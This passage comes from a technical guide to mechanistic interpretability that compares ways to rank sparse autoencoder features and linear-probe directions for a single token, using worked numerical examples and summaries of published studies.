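| Raw activation | 40 | 22 | 15 | A, B, C |
| Activation times decoder norm | 40 | 11 | 15 | A, C, B |
| Activation minus corpus mean | 2 | 21.99 | 14.7 | B, C, A |
| Fraction of corpus maximum | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.20 | B, A, C |

Feature A has the highest raw activation, but it fires on 95% of all tokens, is almost exactly at its usual level here, and would also rank first on most other tokens. Feature B fires on one token in 2,000, so its presence is much more informative. However, B ranks above C only because their activations are in different units. Subtracting the mean and then multiplying by the decoder norm gives scores of 2 for A, 11 for B and 14.7 for C, which produces a fifth order: C, B, A.

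All three features are firing at about their normal strength, even though C is at only 0.20 of its maximum. Dividing the corpus mean by the density gives a feature's average activation when it fires, which is 40 for A, 20 for B and 15 for C. C's fraction is low only because it once reached 75 on some passage, while B's activation rarely differs much from 20 when it fires.

The difference score cannot be calculated from the table. If A's activation were 39 after "branch" replaced "bank", its difference would be 1. If B's activation fell from 22 to 0, its difference would be 22. But if B stayed at 22, it would be responding to the context, and none of the four scores in the table would show this. The best single score for judging what a token represents is the difference score multiplied by the decoder norm. Raw activation and density belong next to it in the table because they show whether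 the feature is faint or fires everywhere.

### Several tokens at once

An analyst studying a word that spans several tokens, a phrase or a whole text has to combine each feature's activations into one number. Goodfire's documentation lists four ways to do this: the number of tokens on which the feature fires (the default), or the mean, maximum or sum of its activations. Three more invented features, on a four-token phrase, show how much the results can differ.

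| | Activations | Maximum | Mean | Sum | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature P | 30, 0, 0, 0 | 30 | 7.5 | 30 | 1 |
| Feature Q | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 36 | 4 |
| Feature R | 0, 20, 20, 0 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 2 |

The maximum gives the order P, R, Q, and favours features that respond sharply to a single token. The count gives Q, R, P. It ignores activation strength, so it favours features for the general topic and features that fire everywhere. The sum and the mean both give R, Q, P. Their rankings always agree on a single text, because the mean is the sum divided by the number of tokens. Averaging over only the tokens where the feature fires instead gives P, R, Q.

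The sum and the count grow with text length, and so does the maximum, because a longer text has more chances to produce a high value. Comparing long texts with short ones could therefore show feature differences caused by length rather than content. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* uses the maximum and cuts every text off at 64 tokens, which limits the problem.

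When the tokenizer splits a word, it is better to keep the positions separate at first. A feature that fires on the first piece may be responding to the letters in that piece, and summing across positions would mix it with features that respond to the completed word.

### Dominance

Dominance is a feature's share of the total feature activation on one input:

ρᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) / (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x))

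If A, B and C were the only features firing on the token, their dominance would be 52%, 29% and 19%. On a single token, dominance gives the same order as raw activation, because it divides every feature by the same total. It is useful for showing how much of the token's activation a feature accounts for, and for averaging across tokens without giving more weight to tokens with large activations. The formula leaves out the decoder norm, so it still has the problem with units when the decoder columns have unequal lengths. With the norms included, the shares in the example would be 61%, 17% and 23%.

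Zhang and Wang's benchmark uses the average of ρᵢ(x) over many inputs to compare features in more than 600 dictionaries, most of them for small models. In the median dictionary, the ten most frequently firing features held 7.8% of the activation on each input. The middle half of dictionaries ranged from 3.8% to 12.4%, and in some the ten features held over 30%. The median is not very striking, since ten features that fired on every token would hold 10% of the activation if each token had 100 equally strong features. The cases above 30% are more worrying, because a small fixed group of features takes up much of the activation on every token.

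The median share of the top ten varied widely by architecture, at 15.1% for BatchTopK, 12.0% for TopK and 4.5% for JumpReLU. Dictionaries with fewer active features tended to have more dominant ones. For GPT-2 small, this held in 17 of 18 combinations of width and architecture.

Zhang and Wang then tested whether dominant features are easier to explain than others. They divided the features of each dictionary into four groups by average dominance. For each sampled feature, one language model read strongly activating examples and wrote an explanation. Another model received only the explanation and three new examples, one each from the low, middle and high ranges of the feature's activation. It had to order the examples by activation, which random guessing would do correctly one time in six.

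The most dominant quarter scored 61.8%, against 64.1% for the other three. The gap appeared in 65% of dictionaries and persisted when Zhang and Wang matched features by how often they fire. It was 5.9 points for BatchTopK and 5.1 for TopK, but JumpReLU showed no significant gap. Zhang and Wang suspect this is because their JumpReLU dictionaries had a high L0, since JumpReLU showed the strongest gap on artificial data. In a dictionary of 16,000 features, the top quarter contains 4,000, so the result describes a broad class rather than the few most dominant features. An average gap of 2.3 points is no reason to distrust any particular dominant feature, but it is evidence against assuming that the features which account for most of the activation will be the clearest.

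The evidence on redundancy is more directly relevant to a ranked list. Zhang and Wang called two features redundant if the cosine between their decoder columns was at least 0.7. In the median dictionary, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature. Depending on the architecture, 21% to 40% of the ten most dominant features had a redundant partner within that quarter.

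Redundant features need not fire together. In a TopK dictionary for Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose", yet their decoder columns have a cosine of 0.74. In the sample, they fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Zhang and Wang added each column to the activations at positions where neither feature was active, and the two columns changed the model's output in very similar ways. They call this pattern feature sharding. About a fifth of decoder-aligned pairs fired at largely separate positions.

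Sharding can distort a ranking of features for a token. If one feature fires on "bank" after "the" and another fires on it after "her", each gets only part of the score a single feature would have had, and both may rank below features that matter less. The analyst can quickly compute the cosines between the decoder columns of the top 50 or so features. If a pair's cosine exceeds 0.7, the analyst can add their contributions, rank the pair as one entry, and record which feature fired in which context.

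### Dense features and the cost of removing them

Feature A in the worked example is a dense feature, usually defined as one that fires on more than 10% of tokens. Dense features are hard to avoid. In Zhang and Wang's ReLU, JumpReLU and Gated dictionaries, the most frequently firing feature typically fired on about 99% of inputs. Removing dense features makes a token's feature list much easier to read, and many researchers have suspected they are by-products of training anyway.

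Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue against that view in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They took a dictionary for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of its dense features from the model's activations, and trained a new dictionary on the remainder. The new dictionary learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense features, the new dictionary still learned dense ones. If density came from the training procedure alone, dense features should have reappeared in both cases.

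They also found that dense features tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A feature's activation cannot be negative, so a dictionary needs two features to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) had already described opposing pairs in dictionaries for GPT-2 small, where the less dense member always seemed uninterpretable, and conjectured that the pairs resulted from failed optimisation. The retraining experiment suggests instead that the pairs represent something real, although it does not establish this for any given pair.

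Sun and colleagues sorted the dense features they could explain into six classes.

| Class | What the features track | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Correlation with that distance |
| Context-binding | The current main idea, which differs from text to text | Steering moves the output towards that idea |
| Nullspace | A part of the residual stream with little direct effect on the next token | Ablating some of them changes how spread out the predictions are |
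| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens most affected share a letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to function words | Part of speech predicts firing, with an AUC of about 0.8 |
| Principal-component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine above 0.75 with that direction |

Whether a density filter removes useful information about a token depends on the class of feature it removes. A meaningful-word feature carries information about the token itself, and these features appear mainly in early layers. Position features were also among the densest in GPT-2 small, where *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found one that grew more active later in the text and fired on about 40% of tokens. Removing that feature doesn't harm a study of what "bank" means. Keeping an alphabet feature can mislead, because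 a feature for the letter "b" that fires on "bank" concerns the next word.

Context-binding features are hard to label because their meaning appears to depend on the text. In one text, a pair of them seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model with such pairs and asked a language model to judge which feature's examples the output resembled. The judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A feature like this may carry quite specific information about the token in its context, but a label based on passages from across a corpus would miss it, and the analyst would probably dismiss the feature as noise.

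Sun and colleagues acknowledge limits to this argument. They explained fewer than half of the dense features, almost all in one small model, and they suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparser ones. The retraining experiment also shows only that the activations contain a set of dense directions, so a dictionary's individual features could still be wrong even if together they span the right space.

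Delisle and Tan found that this can happen with the direction of greatest variance. They ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when each was ablated. In the worst-affected models, about 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a second training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 chosen at random. Many of the top features were fragments of the dominant direction, which each dictionary had split differently. Features almost parallel to that direction recurred in every run. Gemma 2 2B, the model behind most of Sun and colleagues' evidence, did not have this problem, and 87% of its top 50 recurred. The two results are therefore compatible, but Gemma results that support trusting dense features may not carry over to GPT-2 or Qwen.

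Delisle and Tan's remedy also filters features more precisely than density does. They compute the squared cosine between each feature's decoder column and the dominant direction, and leave the aligned features out of the ranking. The fragments had squared cosines of at least 0.01 or 0.03, depending on the model, and made up about 1% of live features. This filter removes the features most likely to be accidents of training and keeps dense features unrelated to the dominant direction.

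A density filter is still useful for reading a list quickly. For a finding that others will rely on, it is better to put the dense features in a second list, sorted by how much their activation differs between contexts with and without the token. Most will show almost no difference, and the analyst can set those aside. Any that change when "branch" replaces "bank" deserve the same attention as a sparse feature.

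## Finding a token's features from weights and vocabulary scans

Test texts show which features fire on a token in the contexts the analyst chose. Two other methods take less work, need no corpus, and can find features tied to the token itself. One compares the token's embedding with the dictionary's weights, without running the model. The other puts each token in the vocabulary into a very short text, runs the model on it, and records which features fire. Both methods cover the whole vocabulary, so they also show which other tokens a feature responds to.

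### Comparing weights with embeddings

The dot product of feature i's encoder row with token t's embedding, eᵢ · E(t), is a first estimate of how strongly the token activates the feature. A single matrix multiplication gives this estimate for every feature.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) uses this encoder score to find the input tokens that a feature responds to. It uses a separate score, computed from the decoder column, to find the output tokens that the feature makes more likely.

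Cosine similarity is the same dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors. It removes the advantage of long encoder rows when ranking features on one token, and the advantage of long embeddings when ranking tokens on one feature.

The post *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists* presents a tool that uses cosine distance to list the tokens closest to a feature's direction in four dictionaries for Gemma-2B. Whichever direction the user picks, roughly the same hundred tokens top the list, and they are the ones closest to the average embedding. The tool corrects for this by dividing each token's cosine distance from the feature by its cosine distance from the average embedding, then ranking the smallest ratios first. Raising the numerator to a power above one can improve the list, but the best power varies between features and the user has to find it by trial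 and error.

The same problem affects a ranking of features for one token, because a feature whose encoder row points along the average embedding scores highly with every token. Subtracting the feature's average score over the vocabulary removes this effect:

eᵢ · E(t) − average of eᵢ · E(s) over all tokens s = eᵢ · (E(t) − Ē)

where Ē is the average embedding. Dividing the result by the standard deviation of the feature's scores gives a z-score, which shows how far the token stands out from the rest of the vocabulary.

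*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses z-scores in this way in WeightLens, a method for describing transcoder features from their weights. WeightLens keeps tokens with a z-score of at least 4 for GPT-2 and 4.5 for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. If scores followed a normal distribution, about one of Gemma's 256,000 tokens and one or two of GPT-2's 50,000 would pass these cutoffs by chance for each feature. WeightLens therefore runs the candidate tokens through the model and keeps only those on which the feature fires. An analyst working with an SAE should do the same.

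### Why the comparison fails in later layers

At a later layer, the encoder reads the embedding plus u, everything that earlier layers have added. Leaving out any position information, its dot product is

eᵢ · x = eᵢ · E(t) + eᵢ · u

The embedding comparison captures only the first of the two terms, but an active feature's value depends on the whole dot product, as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) points out.

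Suppose a feature's dot product with the embedding of "bank" is 1 and its bias is −2. The embedding alone gives a sum of −1, so the feature looks unrelated to the word. But if earlier layers add a vector with a dot product of 4 in "river bank", the feature fires there with an activation of 3. It doesn't fire in "investment bank" if the vector they add there has a dot product of −1.

Even a feature that fires on every "bank" in every text could have no overlap with the token's embedding. An early MLP can respond to "bank" by writing a new vector that also identifies the word but points in a different direction, and a later feature may read that vector instead. WeightLens handles some of these cases by following connections between features. It takes the dot product of an earlier feature's decoder column with the later feature's encoder row, and if the result is an outlier, the earlier feature's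 tokens become candidates for the later one. Golimblevskaia and colleagues note that such connections do not always hold across contexts, which is another reason to test the candidates in the model.

Liu and Deng measured how quickly the embedding comparison stops working in deeper layers. They counted a feature as tied to particular tokens if its ten best-matching tokens had similar spellings and embeddings, and if its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of features that passed was very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. They set each threshold at the median of an early layer, so the result shows how the share changes with depth, not the true share of word-related features.

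In Gemma 2 the share fell through the middle layers and then rose again towards the end. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to look up embeddings and to score possible next tokens, and in its public dictionaries the encoder and decoder directions are closely aligned. A late feature that makes "bank" more likely as the next word will therefore also match the embedding of "bank". A high score in a late layer could easily come from a feature that fires just before the word, so the rise doesn't mean that the late layers go back to recognising input words.

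In one example from the post on token lists, the method found only part of a feature. The list for this layer 10 feature had fewer numerical tokens than the post's author expected. A commenter suggested that the feature responds to a number such as "94" only where the context makes it likely to be a year, so the bare token is not close to the feature's direction. The author agreed that losing context is a serious drawback, but noted that many features fire on any form of one word, and a token list describes those well.

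### How many features belong to a single word

A word may not have a feature of its own. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searches 3.9 million features in six models for single-token features, defined as those whose activation is dominated by one vocabulary item and its variants. Its main detector uses the 20 top-activating tokens that Neuronpedia stores for each feature. Those tokens come from a corpus, but reusing them requires no new runs of the model.

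The detector computes two numbers. The gap ratio measures how far the strongest activation v₁ exceeds the second strongest v₂:

gap = (v₁ − v₂) / v₁

Lexical purity is the share of the k stored slots that the most frequent word takes up:

purity = (slots with the most frequent word) / k

Purity is calculated without regard to capitalisation or leading spaces, and inflected forms with the same stem count as one word. A feature passes if its gap is at least 0.3, its purity is at least 0.6, and its token is a complete word with a leading space. For example, if the top two activations are 10 and 6, the gap is (10 − 6)/10 = 0.4. If 14 of the 20 slots contain the same word, the purity is 14/20 = 0.7. This feature meets both thresholds. If the second activation were 8, the gap would be 0.2 and the feature would fail.

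The gap ratio is the weaker of the two measures. Its second activation can come from the same word as the first, so a dependable detector that fires at 50, 49 and 48 on three instances of "bank" would get a gap of 0.02 and fail. Comparing the highest activation with the highest one on a different word would avoid this. The cutoff of 0.3 is also low. Cho and colleagues calculate that with random activations on 20 tokens, one feature in a hundred would have a gap above 0.77, so a gap of 0.3 alone could easily occur by chance.

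The complete-word rule removes far more features than the choice of cutoffs. In GPT-2 small, 4,227 features met the cutoffs for gap and purity, but only 364 remained after the rule excluded word fragments and other tokens without a leading space. Some of the remaining features are still impure. For example, the feature for "Parks" has a purity of 0.64, and its top activations also include "parking" and "Recreation".

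The reported prevalence falls as models get larger.

| Model | Layers | Reported prevalence | Approximate share of all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 1.48% | 0.12% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 0.47% | 0.02% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 0.14% | 0.003% |

The last two columns differ because Cho and colleagues add up the single-token features from all layers but divide by the width of one layer's dictionary. For GPT-2 small, they divide 364 by 24,576, although the 12 dictionaries together have 294,912 features. The last column also divides by the number of layers. Single-token features are rare on either measure. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so at most 0.7% of them have a feature of their own by this definition. Common content words are the most likely to have one. Two-thirds of the single-token features in GPT-2's first layer are for tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000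 by frequency. Prevalence also increases with dictionary width, rising in GPT-2 small from 0.8% to 1.48% as the width goes from 4 to 32 times the length of the activation vector.

In GPT-2 small, 331 of the 364 features (91%) are in layer 0, which fits the idea that early layers mostly carry a word's identity. But in Gemma-2-2B, layer 0 has only 3% of the single-token features, and no layer has more than 6%. The layer-by-layer counts for Gemma come from a different detector, so the two models are hard to compare.

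### Detection by decoder alignment

Cho and colleagues needed the other detector because the activation-based one found almost nothing in Llama Scope. The prevalence it measured there was 46 times lower than in Gemma-2-9B, or about one feature in the whole suite for Llama-3.1-8B. They attribute this to the conversion of Llama Scope's dictionaries from TopK to JumpReLU after training, which changed the activation distribution. The highest gap ratio they report is 0.17 for Llama Scope and 0.76 for Gemma Scope, so a fixed cutoff of 0.3 would exclude every Llama Scope feature, whatever it responds to.

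Decoder alignment computes the cosine between a feature's decoder column and every token's embedding, so it uses no activations. It then applies the gap formula to the two highest cosines. A feature passes if this gap is above the 99th percentile for its layer and its highest cosine is above 0.2. The method also excludes features whose best match is whitespace or a special token.

In Llama-3.1-8B, decoder alignment found 2,872 single-token features across 32 layers, about 60% of them in the first six. Each fired on its expected token at least once in 4,096 sequences of text, and ablating most of them lowered the model's score for that token. But firing once in about half a million tokens is an easy test to pass, and it does not show that a feature fires on most uses of its token or stays inactive on other tokens.

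Because the cutoff is a per-layer percentile, decoder alignment can select at most about 1% of a layer's features. Layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B has 328 detections out of 32,768 features, which is exactly at this limit, and layer 2 of Gemma-2-2B has 157 out of a possible 164 or so. The true number in these layers could be higher. The limit also makes the counts more similar across layers, so the flat distribution in Gemma-2-2B is partly a product of the method.

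The choice of detector also changes the comparison between suites. Adding up the layer counts for decoder alignment gives 3,759 features in Gemma-2-9B, or 0.55% of the total, and 0.27% in Llama-3.1-8B. This is a twofold difference, whereas the activation detector gave a 46-fold one. The paper also seems to mix the two methods. It gives Gemma-2-2B a prevalence of 0.50% in layer 0 and 0.47% over all layers, but a single detector with the same denominator could not produce both figures, and 0.50% matches the 82 features that decoder alignment found in layer 0. The general finding that single-word features are rare seems reliable, but the exact percentages should be treated with caution.

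### Scanning the vocabulary

A vocabulary scan runs the model instead of comparing weights. The analyst places each token in turn in a short template, such as a beginning-of-sequence marker followed by the token, and stores the activation of every feature that fires at the token's position.

The result is a table like the one for a corpus, except that each row is a vocabulary entry in the same minimal context. For each feature that fires on "bank", the column shows which other tokens activate it, how many there are, and how "bank" ranks among them. Firing on "bank" means little if the feature also fires on a third of the vocabulary, but a feature that fires only on "bank", "Bank" and "banks" is a good candidate for a word feature.

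The table needs two adjustments for vocabulary scans. The share of the vocabulary that activates a feature differs from the feature's density, because a scan counts "the" and a rare surname equally, while "the" is far more common in ordinary text. Lexical purity also needs changing, because each vocabulary entry appears only once in a scan. A feature for "bank" would fill perhaps six of its top 20 slots with forms of the word and fail the 0.6 cutoff. A simpler measure compares the feature's highest activation on any form of the word with its highest on any other word.

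The scan runs the token through the model's layers, so it can find features that respond to the word after the layers have re-encoded it. If the tokenizer doesn't add a beginning-of-sequence token, the template should begin with other text so that the word isn't in the first position.

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how well scans work. It introduces DAFI, a language-model agent that proposes a description of a feature, then tests and revises it for up to ten rounds. DAFI also describes how a feature affects the model's output, but the scans concern only what activates the feature. In one experiment, DAFI worked on 100 Gemma Scope features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B, starting either from the activating examples stored on Neuronpedia or from a vocabulary scan with the shortest template.

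The Input score measures the quality of the description. A language model writes some texts that should activate the feature according to the description, and some closely related texts that should not. Coverage is the share of the first group that activates the feature, and boundary rejection is the share of the second group that does not. The score is their harmonic mean, 2 × coverage × boundary rejection / (coverage + boundary rejection), which is low if either value is low.

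| Starting evidence | Initial Input score | Final Input score | Final coverage | Final boundary rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored corpus examples | 82.1% | 91.4% | 91.6% | 91.2% |
| Vocabulary scan | 72.7% | 88.5% | 84.8% | 92.6% |

After revision, descriptions based on scans were therefore almost as good as those based on corpus examples, although they started out much worse. The remaining gap comes entirely from coverage. Descriptions based on scans excluded related texts slightly better, but more of the texts that should have activated the feature failed to do so. One likely reason is that a list of isolated tokens gives the agent little information about the contexts a feature also requires.

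The scan covered 255,994 tokens, Gemma's vocabulary without six special tokens. With two positions per text, this comes to 511,988 token positions. Including follow-up scans, one feature took an average of 0.59 million positions, 87% fewer than the 4.72 million in the corpus pass that produced the stored examples. But all 100 features together took 8.79 million positions, 86% more than the corpus pass, because DAFI ran each follow-up scan for only one feature. Only five features needed follow-ups, all at layer 18.

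These requirements matter less to someone studying a single token. The first scan gives activations for every feature at every layer that has a dictionary, so an analyst can save the table and reuse it for any other word. Looking up examples that Neuronpedia already stores for a feature takes no computation.

### What the stored examples had hidden

Feature 1830 at layer 18 is the strongest argument for running a scan even when corpus examples are available. Neuronpedia had 45 examples for it, mostly of the English word "the", and a reader would probably have labelled it a definite-article feature. The scan found 22 tokens that activated the feature, none of which appeared in the stored examples. The strongest were "InThe" (40.25) and "inthe" (29), followed by Italian words for "in the", such as "Nei", "Nella" and "Nel". Related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew also activated it.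 The feature seems to respond to the idea of "in the" across languages, and the English examples presumably show "the" where it follows "in".

DAFI's most specific description of this feature mentioned only the Italian forms, and it got perfect scores for both coverage and boundary rejection. The list of activating tokens was more informative than the scores here, because the feature's highest activation in the scan was on an English string. DAFI's test texts are written from the description, so a description that is too narrow can pass if none of the related texts happens to include what it leaves out.

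An earlier run with six templates produced a similar case. A feature at layer 6 responded most strongly overall to the programming keyword "endforeach", which ranked first in five templates and second in the other. The token was missing from the stored examples. The missing tokens in both cases may still occur in the corpus, because Neuronpedia keeps only a small selection of examples.

### Choosing a method, and what each one misses

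For a dictionary at the first few layers, the embedding comparison is a reasonable first step. It takes seconds, and its errors are easy to catch by running the top candidates through the model. Beyond roughly the first third of the layers, a low score is not evidence that a feature is unrelated to the word. Decoder alignment is more useful for surveying a whole suite than for studying one token, because its per-layer cutoff can reject a good word feature when others in the layer have larger gaps.

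A vocabulary scan is the better default at middle layers, ideally repeated with two or three templates. Features that fire on the token in every template are the best candidates for features of the word itself. They still need checking in natural contexts, because a feature that fires on "bank" in isolation could fail to fire when the sentence is clearly about a river bank.

The main weakness of both methods is that they can miss features that depend on context. In DAFI's first scan, no token activated feature 3450 at layer 18. When the agent put "Despite" before each token, 39 tokens activated it, including "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance". Someone who ran only the first scan would have concluded that the feature was dead or unrelated to these words.

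One extra word was enough in that case, but many features need more context. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) lists a feature that fires only when the current token has already appeared in the prompt, which never happens in a template that contains each token once. Short templates also miss features for the topic of a passage or the position in a long text. Longer templates help only if the analyst can guess which context matters, because there are too many contexts to try them all. Just placing every Gemma token after every other would take about 65 billion texts. Finding these features requires natural text, either in matched sets of sentences or in a search through a corpus.

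## Linear probes, neurons and other directions in the residual stream

The methods so far search a dictionary for features that respond to a token. An analyst who already has a concept in mind, such as the financial sense of "bank", doesn't need the dictionary. They can measure how strongly a token's vector expresses that concept using a single direction, which they can find in several ways.

### Where the direction comes from

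| Direction | How to obtain it | What a high score on a token means |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | Average the activations on texts with the concept, then subtract the average on texts without it | The vector lies towards the positive examples |
| Logistic regression | Train a classifier to predict the concept from activations, and use its weights | The classifier gives the concept a high probability |
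| First principal component | Find the direction of greatest variance among activations on texts with the concept | The vector lies at one end of the main axis of variation |
| Single neuron | Pick one hidden unit of an MLP | The neuron is strongly active |
| Unembedding row | Take the model's output weights for one vocabulary token | The vector favours that token as the next word |

Difference of means and logistic regression both need labelled examples, which the matched sets from the default design provide. Contrasting "bank" with "branch" in the same sentences gives a direction for the word, and contrasting "bank" in sentences about money with "bank" in sentences about rivers gives a direction for the sense.

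Different methods can find different directions for the same concept in the same data. Suppose a concept raises each of two independent coordinates by 1 on average, but the second coordinate has nine times the variance of the first. The difference of means is (1, 1). If each class follows a normal distribution, logistic regression gives the first coordinate about nine times the weight of the second, because the second is noisier. The logistic direction separates the classes better, but the difference of means better describes how the activation changes when the concept is present.

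Finding a principal component requires no negative examples, but the largest variation in the texts may have nothing to do with the concept, and the component's sign is arbitrary. A neuron's score is its activation, which the MLP computes from the residual stream using that neuron's input weights and a nonlinear function.

### Scoring a token by projection

To score a token's activation x on a direction w, subtract the mean activation μ, take the dot product and divide by the length of w:

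score = w · (x − μ) / ‖w‖

Centring subtracts the same number from every token's score on a given direction, so it doesn't change the order of the tokens. But it can change which direction ranks first on a token, as in this invented example. The mean activation of three tokens is (8, 1), direction A is (1, 0) and direction B is (0.6, 0.8).

| Token | Activation | A, raw | B, raw | A, centred | B, centred |
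|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bank" | (9, 4) | 9 | 8.6 | 1 | 3 |
| "the" | (8, −1) | 8 | 4 | 0 | −1.6 |
| "green" | (7, 0) | 7 | 4.2 | −1 | −1.4 |

Without centring, A ranks first on all three tokens, including "bank", and its high scores come almost entirely from the mean. After centring, B ranks first on "bank" by 3 to 1, and "bank" is the only token with a positive score on B.

A difference of means has this problem too. Subtracting one class average from the other cancels the shared mean, but an uncentred activation still contains it when the analyst projects that activation onto the difference.

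### Outlier dimensions

In real models, much of the distortion comes from a few dimensions of the vector. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) splits the cosine similarity of two tokens into one contribution per dimension, uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), and reports that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate the total for any two tokens. Any direction with a sizeable weight on one of those dimensions will give nearly every token a score of the same sign, whatever concept the direction is meant to represent.

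The size of the outliers varies greatly between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) found maximum values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with very large outliers, the first principal component of the middle layers probably describes the outliers rather than the concept.

According to *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025), outliers in layer outputs appear in early layers, persist through the middle ones and diminish in the last. They are therefore present in the middle layers, which are otherwise the best place to study a word.

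Centring alone can make the problem worse. If one position in 200 has a value of 8,000 in some dimension and the others are near zero, the mean in that dimension is 40, and subtracting it shifts every ordinary token by 40. The length filter described earlier should come first, and then the mean of the remaining positions can be subtracted. Dividing each direction's scores by their standard deviation over ordinary tokens then makes directions with different spreads comparable. Models without attention sinks need the same check, since *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* notes that one modification of the attention formula removes the sinks but leaves the massive activations.

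### Choosing among probes

An activation vector has hundreds or thousands of entries, so a classifier can often fit 100 training examples perfectly even if their labels are random. The analyst should therefore judge the classifier by its accuracy on held-out examples, using validation data to choose the layer, method and settings, and then using the test data once.

A random split is often too easy, because it puts near-copies of the training texts in the test set. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead keeps entire types of scenario out of training. For "bank", this could mean training on sentences about loans and testing on sentences about branch closures.

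Held-out data can't reveal a shortcut that is present in both the training and held-out data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found such a shortcut in a public dataset of human and AI-written text. A single SAE feature separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. The probe used activations from the last token, and the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop, while the human texts were more likely to end in a space. A logistic regression probe trained on the same data was also most active on punctuation.

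The main defence against a probe that relies on surface differences is to use matched negatives, which share everything with the positives except the concept. *Excess Separability* (2026) adds a useful test, which is to compare the probe with the strongest possible classifier trained only on the surface differences between the two sets. If word counts and punctuation predict the label as well as the activations do, we learn little about the model from the probe's accuracy.

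A probe may also memorise the labels instead of reading the property from the activations, and control tasks are designed to address this. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced them in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, for part-of-speech tagging on ELMo, an early language model. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same in every sentence, and trained a second probe to predict these tags. Because the tags are random, the probe can only succeed by learning them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

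| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The accuracies on the real task are almost identical, but the large MLP memorises far better, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the model. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher tagging accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may give higher accuracy because the word's identity is easier to read from it.

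*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it always has the same tag in the control task, so the best possible model for the task simply memorises each word's tag. This works only if the same words occur in the training and test data. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) therefore uses control splits that share no words or word sequences, so memorising them doesn't help.

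Selectivity is hard to interpret when the property is the word itself. Li and Subramani trained probes on 25 models to predict a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", and its inflection, such as past tense. In English, linear probes identified the base form with 80% to 100% accuracy in early layers, but selectivity was close to zero. For inflection, accuracy was mostly above 90% and selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6. Li and Subramani conclude that surface correlations drive most of the accuracy on base forms. But a model that represented every word perfectly would also give a selectivity near zero, because the written word almost fully determines both the base form and the random tag used in the control task, so both tasks would be easy.

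This kind of control task fails when only one word is under study, because every example of "bank" would get the same random tag. The control must instead target another property the probe could use, such as position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Transplants succeed more often with states from early in the chain. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a control probe can learn only the effect of position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC (another name for the AUC used earlier) in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For "bank", the analyst could shuffle sense labels among sentences of the same length or topic.

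Shuffling labels across the whole dataset is a much weaker control. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), a three-class probe had an accuracy of 69% to 91%, depending on the model, but only 33% when trained on shuffled labels. Almost any probe should fall close to chance in this way. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to a punctuation shortcut just as thoroughly as their link to the concept, so this control can reveal mistakes in the evaluation but can't show whether the probe relies on a shortcut.

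### SAE features against simple probes

An analyst who already knows which concept to look for can search for a matching SAE feature or train a probe. Two studies from 2025 compared these options, and both favoured the probe.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each. It drew 500 concepts per layer from the descriptions of Gemma Scope features on Neuronpedia. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of them positive, and about 72 test texts. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives. The test set also included hard negatives, which use a related word in a sense that doesn't fit the concept. The table gives the average AUROC over the four layers for selected methods.

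| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe (logistic regression) | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model to rate the text | 0.929 |
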